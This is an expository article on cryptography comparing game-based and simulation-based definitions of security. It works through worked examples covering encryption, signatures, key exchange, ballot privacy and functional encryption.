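# Simulation-based and game-based definitions of security

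## What are the two ways to define security?

Cryptography is the study of how to communicate and compute when somebody may be trying to interfere. Encryption keeps a message private, a digital signature shows who sent it, and other protocols let several people compute a joint result without showing one another their data. Since the early 1980s, cryptographers have defined mathematically what it means for such schemes to be secure, using two styles of definition. A game-based definition describes a contest between an attacker and a program called the challenger. A scheme counts as secure if no efficient attacker wins noticeably more often than a stated baseline. A simulation-based definition describes an ideal system that is secure by construction. The real scheme counts as secure if anything an attacker can achieve against it, an attacker could also achieve against the ideal system.

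The two styles have a common origin. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, gave the first rigorous account of secure encryption against attackers with limited computing power, which they reworked in the journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984). Before then, according to Rogaway (2004) in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, the field consisted of schemes and attacks, and the only reason to trust a scheme was that clever people had failed to break it. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, then introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a listener that a statement is true and convey nothing else. They also introduced the simulator, which gives the second style its name. Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, extended the idea to protocols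 that run alongside arbitrary other programs.

### What a definition has to fix

A definition of security has three parts: the type of object, what the attacker may do, and what counts as success. They are easiest to see in a small example that Rogaway uses, the pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that should look random. The seed has to be random because an attacker could have any fixed output string built in and check for it.

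A definition of security starts with the object's type. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is any function from n-bit strings to N-bit strings, where N is larger than n. The output doesn't have to look random, so a function that ignores its 100-bit seed and always outputs 200 zeros is still a pseudorandom generator, though a very bad one. Rogaway insists on separating what an object is from how good it is, because nobody can specify how good an object is before specifying what it is.

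Quality comes from a pair of games. The attacker has a button, and each press produces a string. In Game 1 the challenger picks a fresh random seed at every press and returns the generator's output. In Game 0 the challenger returns N truly random bits. The attacker presses as often as it likes and then outputs a single bit, 1 if it judges that it is in Game 1 and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is

Pr[attacker outputs 1 in Game 1] − Pr[attacker outputs 1 in Game 0].

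An attacker needs only one press to beat the all-zeros generator. It outputs 1 if the string is 200 zeros and 0 otherwise. It always outputs 1 in Game 1, but in Game 0, where the 200 bits are random, it outputs 1 with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰. Its advantage is therefore 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is almost the maximum of 1.

An attacker with unlimited time can defeat even a good generator. A 100-bit seed can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible outputs, so an attacker that tries every seed and looks for a match has an advantage of at least 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰. This attack takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is infeasible. Definitions therefore cover only efficient attackers, and they tolerate a tiny advantage.

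The traditional, asymptotic way to make "efficient" and "tiny" exact uses a security parameter n, roughly the key length. An attacker is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n. An advantage is negligible if, for every constant c, it drops below 1/nᶜ once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not. Bellare and Rogaway popularised an alternative, concrete security, which leaves both words undefined. Their theorems give the attacker's advantage as a function of its resources, and the user of the scheme decides whether that advantage is small enough. Rogaway thinks the core idea of a definition usually carries over from one approach to the other, though he also blames the early preference for asymptotics for driving practitioners away.

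The attacker's powers matter much more for encryption than for a generator, where the attacker can only request output. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker chooses messages and receives their encryptions, and it can base each choice on the ciphertexts it already has. Few real eavesdroppers can do that. Rogaway defends the assumption for block ciphers, the keyed scrambling functions, such as AES, that designers use to build larger schemes. He argues that the assumption works because AES seems to withstand such attackers, and a component that withstands them allows simple proofs about the schemes that contain it. He did not intend the definition to describe a particular attacker. Giving the attacker more power than it will have in practice errs on the side of safety.

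When designers leave the meaning of success vague, their scheme can be broken quickly. Around 2001 the US National Security Agency released dual counter mode, a scheme for efficient authenticated encryption, which keeps messages private and exposes forgeries. Rogaway broke it less than a day after reading the specification, and Donescu, Gligor and Wagner broke it independently. Rogaway's explanation is that academics had in mind a definition of authenticated encryption that made the flaw fairly obvious, while the agency's designers had none. This is a guess about other people's thinking, but it fits a wider pattern he reports, in which whoever first writes down a definition for a complicated goal tends to break all the existing protocols for it without much effort.

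### Encryption as a game

The tempting winning condition for an attack on encryption is that the attacker recovers the message. It is too weak. Goldwasser and Micali compared the result to covering one's face with a handkerchief: friends and family will still recognise the wearer, and strangers can still see height and hair colour. In the same way, a function that is hard to reverse on random numbers might be easy to reverse on English sentences, or might give away the suit of a playing card to somebody who cannot work out the whole card. (The two were interested in playing poker over the telephone.)

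They dealt with partial information by comparing the attacker's success with that of someone guessing without the ciphertext. Suppose a yes-or-no property holds of a message with probability p, where p is at least one half. Anyone can say "yes" without looking at the ciphertext and be right with probability p. Under their 1982 definition, an attacker has an ε advantage only if it is right with probability greater than p + ε.

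The game in common use today drops the property and lets the attacker choose the messages. Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, sets it out for public-key encryption, in which anybody can encrypt with a published key and only the holder of a matching secret key can decrypt. It runs as follows:

1. The challenger generates a public key and a secret key and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁, and sends them to the challenger.
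3. The challenger tosses a fair coin to obtain a bit b, encrypts m_b and returns the ciphertext.
4. The attacker outputs a bit b′, its guess at b.

The attacker's advantage is |Pr[b′ = b] − 1/2|, and the scheme is secure if this is negligible for every efficient attacker. Cryptographers call this property IND-CPA, for indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack. In public-key encryption, the attacker can encrypt any message itself. If the sender and receiver share a secret key instead, the challenger must also encrypt messages for the attacker on request. In the lecture slides *Provable Security in the Computational Model*, Pointcheval defines a similar advantage as twice the success probability minus one, so a perfect attacker scores 1 instead of 1/2.

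The definition is strong because the attacker, who already knows both messages, only has to learn a single bit: which one was encrypted. If ciphertexts revealed any usable feature of a message, such as its first letter, the attacker could pick two messages that differ in that feature and win. The game derives from Goldwasser and Micali's polynomial security, in which one program, the message-finder, searches for two messages whose encryptions a second program, the line-tapper, can tell apart.

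They also pointed out that encryption in which each message has only one ciphertext, as in the basic form of RSA, cannot pass this test. The attacker encrypts m₀ with the public key, compares the result with the ciphertext it received, and correctly identifies the encrypted message every time. A secure scheme has to use randomness as it encrypts, so that every message has many possible ciphertexts, and this requirement was later adopted in practice.

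The baseline, or target probability, depends on the goal. Shoup describes a game as an interaction, an event that counts as the attacker's success, and a target that the event's probability must not noticeably exceed. The target is 1/2 for guessing a coin toss and 0 for forging a signature, since the chance of forging a valid signature by luck is negligible. The target can also be the probability of some event in a second game, where the same attacker faces a different challenger, as in the generator example.

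### How a reduction works

A proof that a public-key scheme passes such a test assumes that some mathematical problem is hard. The proof is a reduction, a procedure that uses any successful attacker on the scheme as a component in a program that solves the problem. If the problem is hard, no such attacker exists.

ElGamal encryption works in a group, a set whose elements can be multiplied and divided, with a fixed element g whose powers include every element of the group. The secret key is a random exponent x, and the public key is gˣ. To encrypt a message m, also a group element, the sender picks a random exponent y and sends the pair (gʸ, gˣʸ·m). The receiver raises gʸ to the power x to get gˣʸ, then divides gˣʸ·m by it to recover m. The hardness assumption, decisional Diffie–Hellman, is that no efficient program can distinguish triples of the form (gˣ, gʸ, gˣʸ) from (gˣ, gʸ, gᶻ), where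 z is a third random exponent chosen independently of x and y.

Given any efficient attacker in the IND-CPA game, the reduction receives a triple (A, B, C) of unknown form and plays the challenger, which it can do without knowing x or y. It gives the attacker A as the public key, receives m₀ and m₁, picks a random bit b, and sends back (B, C·m_b) as the ciphertext. The reduction outputs 1 if the attacker guesses b correctly and 0 otherwise.

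If C is gˣʸ, everything the attacker sees is exactly as in the real game, so the reduction outputs 1 as often as the attacker wins. If C is gᶻ, it is a uniformly random group element independent of A and B. Multiplying m_b by C then gives a uniformly random element for either message, so the ciphertext carries no information about b and the attacker is right with probability exactly 1/2. The probability that the reduction outputs 1 therefore differs between the two cases by |Pr[b′ = b] − 1/2|, which is the attacker's advantage. An attacker with a noticeable advantage would thus give a program that distinguishes the triples equally well, in about the same running time.

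### Ideal systems and simulators

The second style starts from a plainer requirement, that the ciphertext should reveal nothing about the message. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) explains why this is hard to define precisely. An attacker may already know that the message is in English before seeing any ciphertext. It can then output something true about the message through no fault of the encryption scheme, so the definition must test whether the ciphertext helped the attacker.

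Goldwasser and Micali's answer, semantic security, is that whatever an efficient program can compute about the message from the ciphertext, an efficient program can also compute without it. In the modern form that Lindell gives, a scheme is semantically secure if for every efficient attacker A there is an efficient program A′ such that, for every probability distribution of messages X and every pair of functions f and h,

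Pr[A(Enc(X), |X|, h(X)) = f(X)] < Pr[A′(|X|, h(X)) = f(X)] + a negligible amount.

Here f(X) is the fact that the attacker is after, and h(X) is whatever it has already picked up by other routes. Both programs receive the message length |X|, because encryption does not normally hide it. The function f can be anything, even, as Goldwasser and Micali stress, a function that no program can compute. Only A receives the ciphertext Enc(X). The program A′ inhabits an ideal world in which nobody sends a ciphertext at all, and there it can learn nothing from one. If A can do no better than A′, then A has learned nothing from the ciphertext either. (Shoup attaches the name "semantic security" to the IND-CPA game itself, a common habit, since the two notions are equivalent.)

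A′, called the simulator, can match the attacker A even if A's inner workings are obscure, because it runs A as a subroutine. It doesn't have the real ciphertext, so it generates its own key, encrypts a string of zeros of the right length, gives the result to A and copies whatever A outputs. Lindell regards this trick as typical of every proof in this style: the simulator gives the attacker garbage, and the proof shows that the attacker cannot tell the garbage from the real thing unless some hardness assumption is false.

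Zero knowledge applies the same test to conversations. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a reporter deciding whether to call a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could write, without help, a conversation that nobody could distinguish from the real one, the call would reveal nothing new. Similarly, a proof is zero-knowledge if an efficient program, given only that the statement is true, can produce something indistinguishable from everything the person checking the proof would see. This must hold even if the checker departs from the protocol and asks tricky questions to learn more.

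The journal version, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, has the larger aim of using zero-knowledge proofs to replace trusted parties within protocols. Suppose a protocol would be secure if, at a certain point, an angel or some other trusted party told one participant whether another was being truthful. Replacing that trusted party with a zero-knowledge proof should leave the whole protocol secure. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff could show this in particular cases and believed it held in general, but they could not state the general theorem because nobody yet had a general framework for describing protocols.

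Canetti's definition builds on a line of work that he traces to Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson in 1987. It uses an ideal functionality, an imagined trusted party that collects everyone's inputs, computes the results and gives each participant its output. For an election, the functionality would take the ballots in private and announce the totals. The functionality also specifies the task. If the task permits some leakage, the functionality passes that information to the attacker explicitly, and if the task lets an attacker influence the outcome, the functionality takes instructions from the attacker.

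His framework has one more character, the environment, a program that stands for everything outside the protocol: the users, other protocols running at the same time and the attackers on those protocols. The environment supplies the participants' inputs, reads their outputs and can exchange messages with the attacker at any moment. At the end it outputs one bit, its verdict on whether it has been dealing with the real protocol or with the ideal functionality. A protocol π realises a functionality F if

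for every attacker A there is a simulator S such that, for every environment E, the probability that E outputs 1 differs by at most a negligible amount between π under attack by A and F under attack by S.

Semantic security has the same order of quantifiers. The simulator comes after the attacker, so it may depend on the attacker, as it must to run the attacker as a subroutine. It comes before the environment, so a single simulator must work for every environment, just as A′ must work for every distribution of messages and every f and h. Pointcheval lists two versions of Canetti's definition that change the quantifiers but are equivalent to the original. One lets the simulator depend on the environment as well. The other requires a single simulator that handles only a "dummy" attacker, which relays messages for the environment. The dummy is enough because an environment can contain any attack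 strategy and carry it out through the relay.

Lindell explains that when the attacker controls one of the participants, the simulator must generate messages that look right to the attacker. It must also work out which input the attacker is in effect using, pass that input to the trusted party, and keep the messages consistent with the output that comes back. In return, one comparison covers several requirements, because some environment would detect if the participants' outputs were wrong or the messages revealed too much. A game-based definition generally needs a separate game for each requirement. For example, Rogaway's definition of authenticated encryption has one for privacy and another for forgery. Canetti's definition also guarantees that a protocol remains secure as part of a larger system.

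### Where the styles overlap

The two styles overlap more than their names suggest. The pseudorandom generator has a game-based definition, with a challenger and an advantage. Yet Game 0, a source of perfectly random strings, is effectively an ideal system. The attacker's task is to tell the real object from the ideal one, which is also the environment's task in Canetti's framework. The definition has no simulator because a simulator would have nothing to do. Both the generator and the random source output a string of N bits, so the attacker can interact with either of them directly. With encryption, the real system produces a ciphertext and the ideal system does not, so a simulator has to supply one before an attacker built for the real system can run in the ideal one.

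Games also appear in work on simulation-based security. Goldwasser and Micali explained semantic security through three guessing games. In the first, the attacker guesses f(m) without seeing anything. In the second it has a ciphertext, and in the third it also chooses the function f, knowing the encryption algorithm. A scheme is secure if no attacker does better in the third game than in the first. Their formal 1984 definition compares the attacker's probability of success with that of the best possible blind guess, whereas the later version compares the attacker with a simulator, the program A′. Proofs mix the two styles too. Pointcheval's slides use a sequence of seven games, each a small change from the one before, to outline a proof that a password-based key agreement protocol realises an ideal functionality.

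A workable way to tell the two kinds of definition apart is to look at their quantifiers. If a definition requires only that every efficient attacker have a negligible advantage, it is game-based. If it also requires that for every attacker there exist a simulator, it is simulation-based. Rogaway doubted how much the simulator helps people understand the security goal. In zero knowledge, he thought, it captures a strong intuition that a person who could have produced something alone has not learned it from anyone else. For tasks such as distributing keys or bit commitment (the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope), he found its role much more technical, and he suspected that the resulting definitions were harder to grasp than ones written directly for the task.

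## When do the two styles define the same thing?

An encryption scheme is secure under the IND-CPA game if and only if it is semantically secure. In *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems*, Micali, Rackoff and Sloan (1987) proved that three very different definitions of secure public-key encryption, two by Goldwasser and Micali and one by Andrew Yao, are equivalent. They took this as evidence that cryptographers had found the right definition. The argument that links the game to the simulator is short, and most later translations between the two styles follow its structure.

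### Encryption, in both directions

The proof is simplest if the sender and receiver share a secret key and the attacker sees a single ciphertext. As a running example, suppose a payroll office encrypts an employee's salary, which is either 48,000 or 61,000 with equal probability.

The easier direction starts from a semantically secure scheme and shows that nobody can win the game. Suppose some attacker, given the ciphertext, names the right salary 70% of the time. In the notation of semantic security, the message X is one of the two salaries, the fact f(X) that the attacker is after is which one it is, and the side information h(X) is the list of both candidates. The simulator A′ gets that list and the length of the message, five digits. Neither depends on which salary the office encrypted, so A′ is right exactly half the time, whatever it does. But semantic security requires some A′ to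 do as well as the attacker, up to a negligible amount. The 70% attacker therefore cannot exist, and the same argument rules out any attacker with a noticeable advantage on any pair of messages. (The equal lengths matter. If the salaries were 9,500 and 61,000, A′ could tell them apart by counting digits.)

The other direction starts from a scheme that passes the game and has to produce a simulator for every attacker A. The candidate is Lindell's simulator, which copies A's answer to encrypted zeros. The question is whether A does noticeably worse on encrypted zeros than on the real ciphertext. Suppose A behaves like this:

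| What the ciphertext contains | Probability that A answers "61,000" |
|---|---|
| 61,000 | 0.8 |
| 48,000 | 0.4 |
| 00000 | 0.5 |

If A always answers with one of the two salaries, it is right with probability (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7 on real ciphertexts. On encrypted zeros, its answer is independent of the salary, so it is right with probability 0.5. The simulator's probability of being right is therefore 0.2 lower than A's.

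That shortfall gives a new attacker, B, a way to win the game. B submits 00000 and 61,000 as its two messages and runs A on the ciphertext that comes back. If A answers "61,000", B guesses that the challenger encrypted the salary, and otherwise it guesses the zeros. B is right with probability (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65, an advantage of 0.15, so the scheme does not meet the game-based definition.

In general, let p be the probability that A computes f(X) correctly from a real ciphertext, and q the probability that it does so from encrypted zeros. The shortfall p − q is an average over the possible values of X, so at least one message x has a shortfall of p − q or more. (In the example, the shortfall is 0.3 for 61,000 and 0.1 for 48,000.) B submits zeros and x, and guesses x whenever A outputs f(x). B's advantage is at least (p − q)/2. If every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage in the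 game, p − q is negligible too, and the simulator works.

B needs f(x), but f can be a function that no program can compute. B therefore has x, h(x) and f(x) built in, with a separate entry for each key length because the best x may change with the length. Lindell calls this built-in information an advice tape and explains that reductions of this kind need it. So the proof shows that B exists without showing how to find it, and "efficient attacker" has to include programs with such advice.

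The two definitions also have to give the attacker the same powers. Suppose a designer alters a secure public-key scheme so that it sends the message unencrypted whenever the message equals the public key. If semantic security covers only messages chosen before the key exists, the altered scheme still satisfies it, since such a message almost never equals the key. But the scheme is not IND-CPA secure, because the attacker in that game sees the public key first and can win by submitting it as one of its two messages. The definitions match again if the semantic version also lets the choice of message depend on the public key. *Equivalence between Semantic Security and Indistinguishability against Chosen Ciphertext Attacks*, by Watanabe, Shikata and Imai, examines the same relation for attackers who can have other ciphertexts decrypted, using an intermediate notion called non-dividability.

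### What the equivalence bought

The game-based definition is much easier to use in proofs. The reduction for ElGamal had to build one ciphertext and check one guess, whereas a direct proof of semantic security would have to cover every distribution of messages, every f and every h. Because the two definitions are equivalent, the shorter proof covers all of these cases.

The simulation-based definition, in turn, shows why the game matters. Semantic security directly rules out an attacker learning, say, whether a salary is above the company average. It isn't obvious that an attacker who can't tell two chosen messages apart also can't learn this. *Universally Composable Notions of Key Exchange and Secure Channels* (Canetti and Krawczyk, 2002) describes the same trade-off elsewhere: definitions by indistinguishability tend to be simpler and more permissive, while definitions by comparison with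 an ideal process usually capture the requirement more convincingly.

The half of the encryption proof showing that simulation-based security implies game-based security also works for many other tasks. Suppose a simulator, given only some permitted leakage, can produce a view that the attacker can't tell from the real one. Two inputs with the same leakage then have the same simulated view, so the attacker can't tell their real views apart. *Secure selections on encrypted multi-writer streams* (2019) uses this argument for encrypted data streams.

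According to Canetti and Krawczyk, the two approaches define different things in most cases other than encryption, and the simulation-based definition is typically stricter. One of their examples is zero knowledge, whose game-like relative is witness indistinguishability. A proof is witness-indistinguishable if the checker can't tell which of several possible secrets the prover used. If only one secret is possible, a proof that reveals it meets this definition but is not zero-knowledge. For signatures, key exchange and voting, cryptographers have nevertheless found definitions that can be translated from one style to the other, each under its own conditions.

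### Signatures

The usual game for signatures tests unforgeability. The challenger generates a secret signing key and a public verification key, and gives the attacker the public key. The attacker can ask for signatures on any messages it likes. It wins if it produces a valid signature on a message it never submitted.

An ideal functionality for signatures sounds easy to write, since it only has to remember what the signer signed. Canetti, in *Selected Topics in Cryptography*, a set of lecture slides, works through four unsatisfactory attempts before reaching one that he accepts:

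1. The functionality records each signed message and answers "yes" or "no" when somebody asks about one. This is too ideal, because it has no keys or signatures at all, and any real scheme has to get them from one person to another.
2. The functionality picks a random public key and random strings as signatures. This is still too ideal, because the keys and signatures of a secure scheme don't have to look random.
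3. The attacker chooses the key and the signature strings. The functionality still rejects any message that an honest signer never signed, but asks the attacker about some of the remaining cases. This is too weak. A dishonest signer could have a signature accepted today and rejected tomorrow, and so disown it.
4. The functionality also records every verdict and repeats it if anybody asks again. This leaves open what happens if somebody checks a signature with the wrong verification key.

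The accepted version ties each session to a named signer and takes the verification key into account when it compares a new signature with earlier verification results. Letting the attacker choose the signatures does no harm, because security depends only on which messages verify, and the functionality controls that.

Canetti then proves that a signature scheme realises this functionality if and only if it is unforgeable, honest signatures verify, and checking the same signature twice gives the same answer. For one direction, suppose a forger succeeds against the scheme. An environment runs the forger, passes its signing requests to the honest signer, and submits the forged signature for checking. The real scheme accepts the forgery noticeably often, but the ideal functionality always rejects it, whatever the simulator does, because the signer never signed that message. The environment can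 therefore tell the two systems apart.

For the other direction, the simulator uses the scheme's own algorithms to generate keys and signatures when the functionality requests them. The two systems then look the same until the real scheme would accept a forgery, meaning a signature on a message that the honest signer never signed. Any environment that can tell the systems apart must produce a forgery, so a forger can run the environment, relay its signing requests to the challenger, and look for the forgery among the signatures that the environment submits for verification.

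Simulation is easy here because signatures keep no messages secret, so the simulator never has to fake anything. It holds a real signing key, so if the attacker takes over the signer partway through, the simulator can hand over an internal state consistent with everything so far. Canetti notes as a corollary that schemes secure against attackers who choose their victims in advance are also secure against attackers who choose them as they go.

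Whether the two styles agree depends heavily on the exact wording of the functionality. *Universally Composable Signatures, Certification and Authentication* (Canetti, 2003) corrects flaws in the signature functionality from Canetti's 2001 paper and in later formulations by others. Newer kinds of signature have needed their own translations between the two styles. *UC4Free existing threshold signatures are UC secure* gives an if-and-only-if result for threshold signatures, which several key-holders must produce together. Adaptor signatures can be completed only with a secret, which the finished signature then reveals. A notice from the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025) describes a paper that found that no scheme could realise an earlier functionality for adaptor signatures. The replacement functionality takes its guarantees from the existing game-based definitions.

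### Key exchange

Two parties run a key-exchange protocol to agree on a secret key over a network that an attacker may control. In the game that Canetti and Krawczyk use, the attacker starts as many sessions as it likes, delivers the messages, and can take over parties and read their internal state. It then picks one uncompromised session as the test. The challenger tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker that session's key or a random value, and the attacker guesses which it received. A protocol is secure if no attacker can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time or make two honest partners end up with different keys.

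The obvious ideal functionality waits until two honest parties ask for a key, then picks a random key and gives it privately to both. Canetti and Krawczyk show that any protocol that realises this functionality also passes the game. The converse is false. Two-message Diffie–Hellman, the oldest protocol in the field, is a counterexample. One party picks a random exponent x and sends gˣ, the other picks y and sends gʸ, and both compute the key gˣʸ. If the attacker can't alter the messages, this protocol passes the game under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption.

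The simulator fails because it has to show the attacker two messages, α and β, before it learns the random key k, which the functionality picks separately. If the attacker then takes over the first party while it is still waiting for its reply, and asks for its exponent, the simulator needs an x′ with gˣ′ = α and βˣ′ = k. The first equation determines x′, so the second holds only if k happens to be the right one of the group's q elements, which has negligible probability 1/q.

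None of this helps a real attacker, because the protocol leaks nothing about the keys of honest parties, and an attacker who takes over a party learns that party's key anyway. Canetti and Krawczyk attributed the failure to a technical loophole in the definition and changed the functionality rather than the protocol.

Their change uses a non-information oracle, a program that sends messages and produces a private output that looks random to anyone who sees only the messages. The new functionality runs such a program, shows its messages to the simulator and uses its private output as the key. If the attacker takes over a party, the simulator also receives the program's internal state. For Diffie–Hellman, the program picks x and y, sends gˣ and gʸ, and outputs gˣʸ. The simulator presents gˣ and gʸ as the protocol's own messages, and if it later has to show how they were produced, it can use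 the x and y from the program's state.

With this relaxation, the two definitions agree. A key-exchange protocol passes the game if and only if it realises the relaxed functionality for some non-information oracle. By this theorem, passing the game guarantees that using the protocol is essentially like receiving an ideal key while the attacker receives some random-looking information that is computationally independent of that key.

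Secure channels, which use the key to send messages, have a similar problem. Most practical encryption schemes fail to realise the obvious functionality, because the simulator has to produce a ciphertext before it knows the message and may later have to explain how that ciphertext encrypts the message. Canetti and Krawczyk relax this functionality in the same way. Small details can also make a key-exchange functionality impossible to realise. *Initiator-Resilient Universally Composable Key Exchange* (Hofheinz, Müller-Quade and Steinwandt, 2003) showed that no protocol can realise one published version if the attacker may take over parties during the run, which disproved a claim made for it. The paper also proposed a modified version that two natural protocols do realise.

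### Ballot privacy with a dishonest bulletin board

Online voting systems such as Helios post encrypted ballots on a public bulletin board, where voters can check that theirs has arrived. Many games for ballot privacy assumed that every honest ballot reaches the board unaltered, although the systems were supposed to protect votes even from a dishonest server. Roenne's attack on Helios violates this assumption. The attacker blocks Alice's first ballot and keeps a copy. Alice thinks something went wrong and votes again, and the attacker then casts the copy as its own vote. If the only other voter is Bob, the result counts Alice's choice twice and Bob's once, which reveals her vote.

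*Fifty Shades of Ballot Privacy* (Cortier, Lallemand and Warinschi, 2020) defines a game where the attacker controls the board. For each honest voter, the attacker names a left vote and a right vote. A hidden coin flip determines whether the attacker sees all the left ballots or all the right ones. The attacker then assembles any board it likes, the challenger announces a result, and the attacker guesses how the coin landed.

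The challenger must always count the left votes, because if it counted the right votes whenever the attacker saw the right ballots, the result alone could reveal the coin. But the attacker may have deleted or shuffled the right ballots. The game therefore includes a recovery algorithm, which determines how the attacker changed the ballots it saw. The challenger makes the same changes to the left ballots and counts those.

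The attacker doesn't win through tampering that the recovery algorithm recognises. Suppose a scheme lets anyone copy a ballot and disguise the copy. The attacker names 1 and 0 as the left and right votes of a single voter, receives one ballot, and posts it together with a disguised copy. If it saw the left ballot, the total is 2. If it saw the right ballot and the recovery algorithm doesn't recognise the copy, the challenger replaces the original with the left ballot but leaves the copy, and the total is 1. The attacker can then tell from the total which ballot it saw, so the scheme fails. If the recovery algorithm does recognise copies, both ballots are replaced, the total is 2 either way, and the same scheme can pass.

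The matching functionalities make a voter's guarantees much clearer than the code of a recovery algorithm does. Each one collects the honest votes, lets the attacker submit a list of changes, checks that the changes are allowed and announces the result. In the strictest version, the attacker can't change honest votes. A weaker version lets the attacker reorder votes and delete those of people who don't check the board, and an even weaker one also lets it replace those people's votes.

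Cortier and colleagues prove that a scheme that is secure in the game realises the functionality that allows the corresponding changes. Their simulator resembles the one for encryption. It gives the attacker fake ballots that all contain the same arbitrary vote, then runs the recovery algorithm on the board the attacker returns. It sends the resulting list of changes to the functionality, which applies them to the real votes.

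The theorem also requires strong consistency, which means that the count reveals the proper result and nothing else. The game can't test for this. For example, a count that dropped the first ballot whenever it was a vote for candidate A would leak information about that vote. But the challenger counts the left votes whatever the coin's value, so the leak wouldn't help the attacker guess the coin. The theorem also assumes an honest setup and honest counting. It shows only that a scheme that satisfies the game under these conditions realises the functionality, so a scheme that fails the game might still realise it.

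The functionalities allow a finer comparison than "secure" or "insecure". If Helios voters may vote more than once, Roenne's attack works and Helios meets none of the four versions that Cortier and colleagues tested. If every voter makes only one ballot and the counting rule ignores who cast each vote, Helios meets the weakest version. The counting rule matters because a dishonest board can swap the ballots of two voters who don't check their ballots, which changes the result if, for example, Alice's vote counts ten times and Bob's three. Of the three systems studied, only Civitas, which was designed to resist coercion, prevents a dishonest board from reordering ballots.

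### What makes a match possible

In all these cases, the simulator can produce everything the attacker expects to see, when the attacker expects it, from what the ideal system has revealed so far. For encryption it needs only the length of the message, and for signatures it needs no secrets. Diffie–Hellman failed at first because a message sent early had to fit a key that the simulator learned later. Cortier and colleagues avoided an older style of voting game, due to Benaloh, for a similar reason. In that game the challenger announces a result only if the honest left and right votes agree, so a simulator would have to post its fake ballots before learning which result they must agree with. Functional encryption, whose keys reveal chosen functions of a message, is the best-known case in which the simulator can't produce what the attacker expects in time.

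A match also requires that every way of telling the real system from the ideal one count as a win in the game. Unforgeability alone doesn't guarantee that honest signatures verify, and the ballot game doesn't rule out a count that leaks information, so each theorem adds the missing requirement as a separate condition.

Some of these matches are better evidence than others that a definition is right. Micali and colleagues compared existing definitions with different motivations, so the agreement is some evidence for them. Canetti and Krawczyk adjusted their functionality until it matched the game, and Cortier and colleagues designed their game with the simulator in mind, so those matches lend the game little independent support. They are still useful because they describe, in terms of an ideal system, what a scheme that passes the game will and won't guarantee.

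## How can an attack game miss what it was meant to capture?

A proof under a game-based definition guarantees only that no efficient attacker wins the game as written. It doesn't rule out attacks that use moves the game leaves out, or attacks that gain something the winning condition doesn't count. For example, a proof under the ballot-privacy game doesn't rule out leaks from the vote count.

Maurer, Rüedlinger and Tackmann (2012), in *Confidentiality and Integrity*, give a drastic example for encryption with a shared secret key. They start with a scheme that is secure under the IND-CPA game and has one possible ciphertext that the encryption algorithm never produces. They then change the decryption algorithm to output the secret key when it receives that ciphertext. Honest messages still decrypt correctly, and the scheme still passes the game, because the game involves no decryption. But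 an attacker who sends the receiver the special ciphertext and sees the decrypted output learns the key. The game therefore omits a realistic attack, since attackers can alter ciphertexts in transit in practical protocols such as TLS, which protects web traffic.

This scheme is contrived, but it matters because a proof that relies only on IND-CPA must hold for every scheme that satisfies it. The game can be fixed by also letting the attacker have any ciphertext decrypted except the one it is trying to break. Cryptographers call the resulting property indistinguishability under chosen-ciphertext attack (IND-CCA).

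### Keys that reveal one function

In ordinary public-key encryption, the holder of the secret key can read the whole message, and everybody else learns at most its length. In functional encryption, an authority with a master secret key issues restricted keys, each of which reveals one function of the encrypted data and nothing else. *Functional Encryption* (Boneh, Sahai and Waters, 2011) gave the first general formal treatment of the idea. One of its examples is a cloud service that stores encrypted photographs. If the police require the service to search for a particular face, the service needs a key that decrypts the images containing that face and reveals nothing about the others.

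A functional encryption scheme for a function F has four algorithms. Setup produces public parameters and a master secret key. Key generation takes the master secret key and a label k, and outputs a restricted key for k. Encryption uses the public parameters to turn a message x into a ciphertext. Decryption uses the restricted key for k to compute F(k, x) from the ciphertext. Everybody also holds an "empty key", which represents whatever the ciphertext reveals openly, such as the length of the message.

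The natural game extends IND-CPA by letting the attacker collect keys:

1. The challenger runs setup and gives the attacker the public parameters.
2. The attacker requests restricted keys for any labels it likes, one after another.
3. The attacker submits two messages, m₀ and m₁, and the challenger encrypts one of them, chosen by a coin toss.
4. The attacker may request more keys, and then guesses which message the challenger encrypted.

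The game requires that F(k, m₀) equal F(k, m₁) for every key k that the attacker obtains, including the empty key. Without this rule, no useful scheme could be secure, because an attacker with a key for which the two values differ could decrypt and compare the result with both values.

Suppose the payroll office gives an auditor a key that reveals only whether a salary is above 50,000. An attacker with this key may not submit 48,000 and 61,000, but it may submit 55,000 and 61,000. If the scheme leaks anything that distinguishes 55,000 from 61,000, the attacker wins. The game works well here because many salaries share the same permitted output.

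### A scheme that hides nothing and passes

Boneh and colleagues found a function for which the rule leaves the attacker no useful moves. A permutation of a set pairs every input with its own output, so that no two inputs share one. It is one-way if it is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse on a random input. Their scheme is supposed to reveal π(x), for a one-way permutation π, and nothing more about x. (Someone might want this for a login server that has to recognise scrambled passwords but shouldn't learn the passwords themselves.)

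Here is a permutation of six values, where π(x) is the remainder on dividing 5ˣ by 7:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π(x) | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The correct scheme uses π(x) itself as the ciphertext, so an encryption of 4 is 2, and everybody can read π(x), as intended. A broken scheme uses x as the ciphertext, so an encryption of 4 is 4. Anyone can still compute π(x) from the ciphertext, but the scheme hides nothing.

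An attacker on the broken scheme has to submit two messages with the same value of π. Each number appears only once in the bottom row of the table, so the two messages must be identical. The ciphertext is then the same however the coin lands, and the attacker guesses right exactly half the time. The attacker's advantage is therefore zero, the best possible result for a scheme, even though this scheme sends its messages in the clear.

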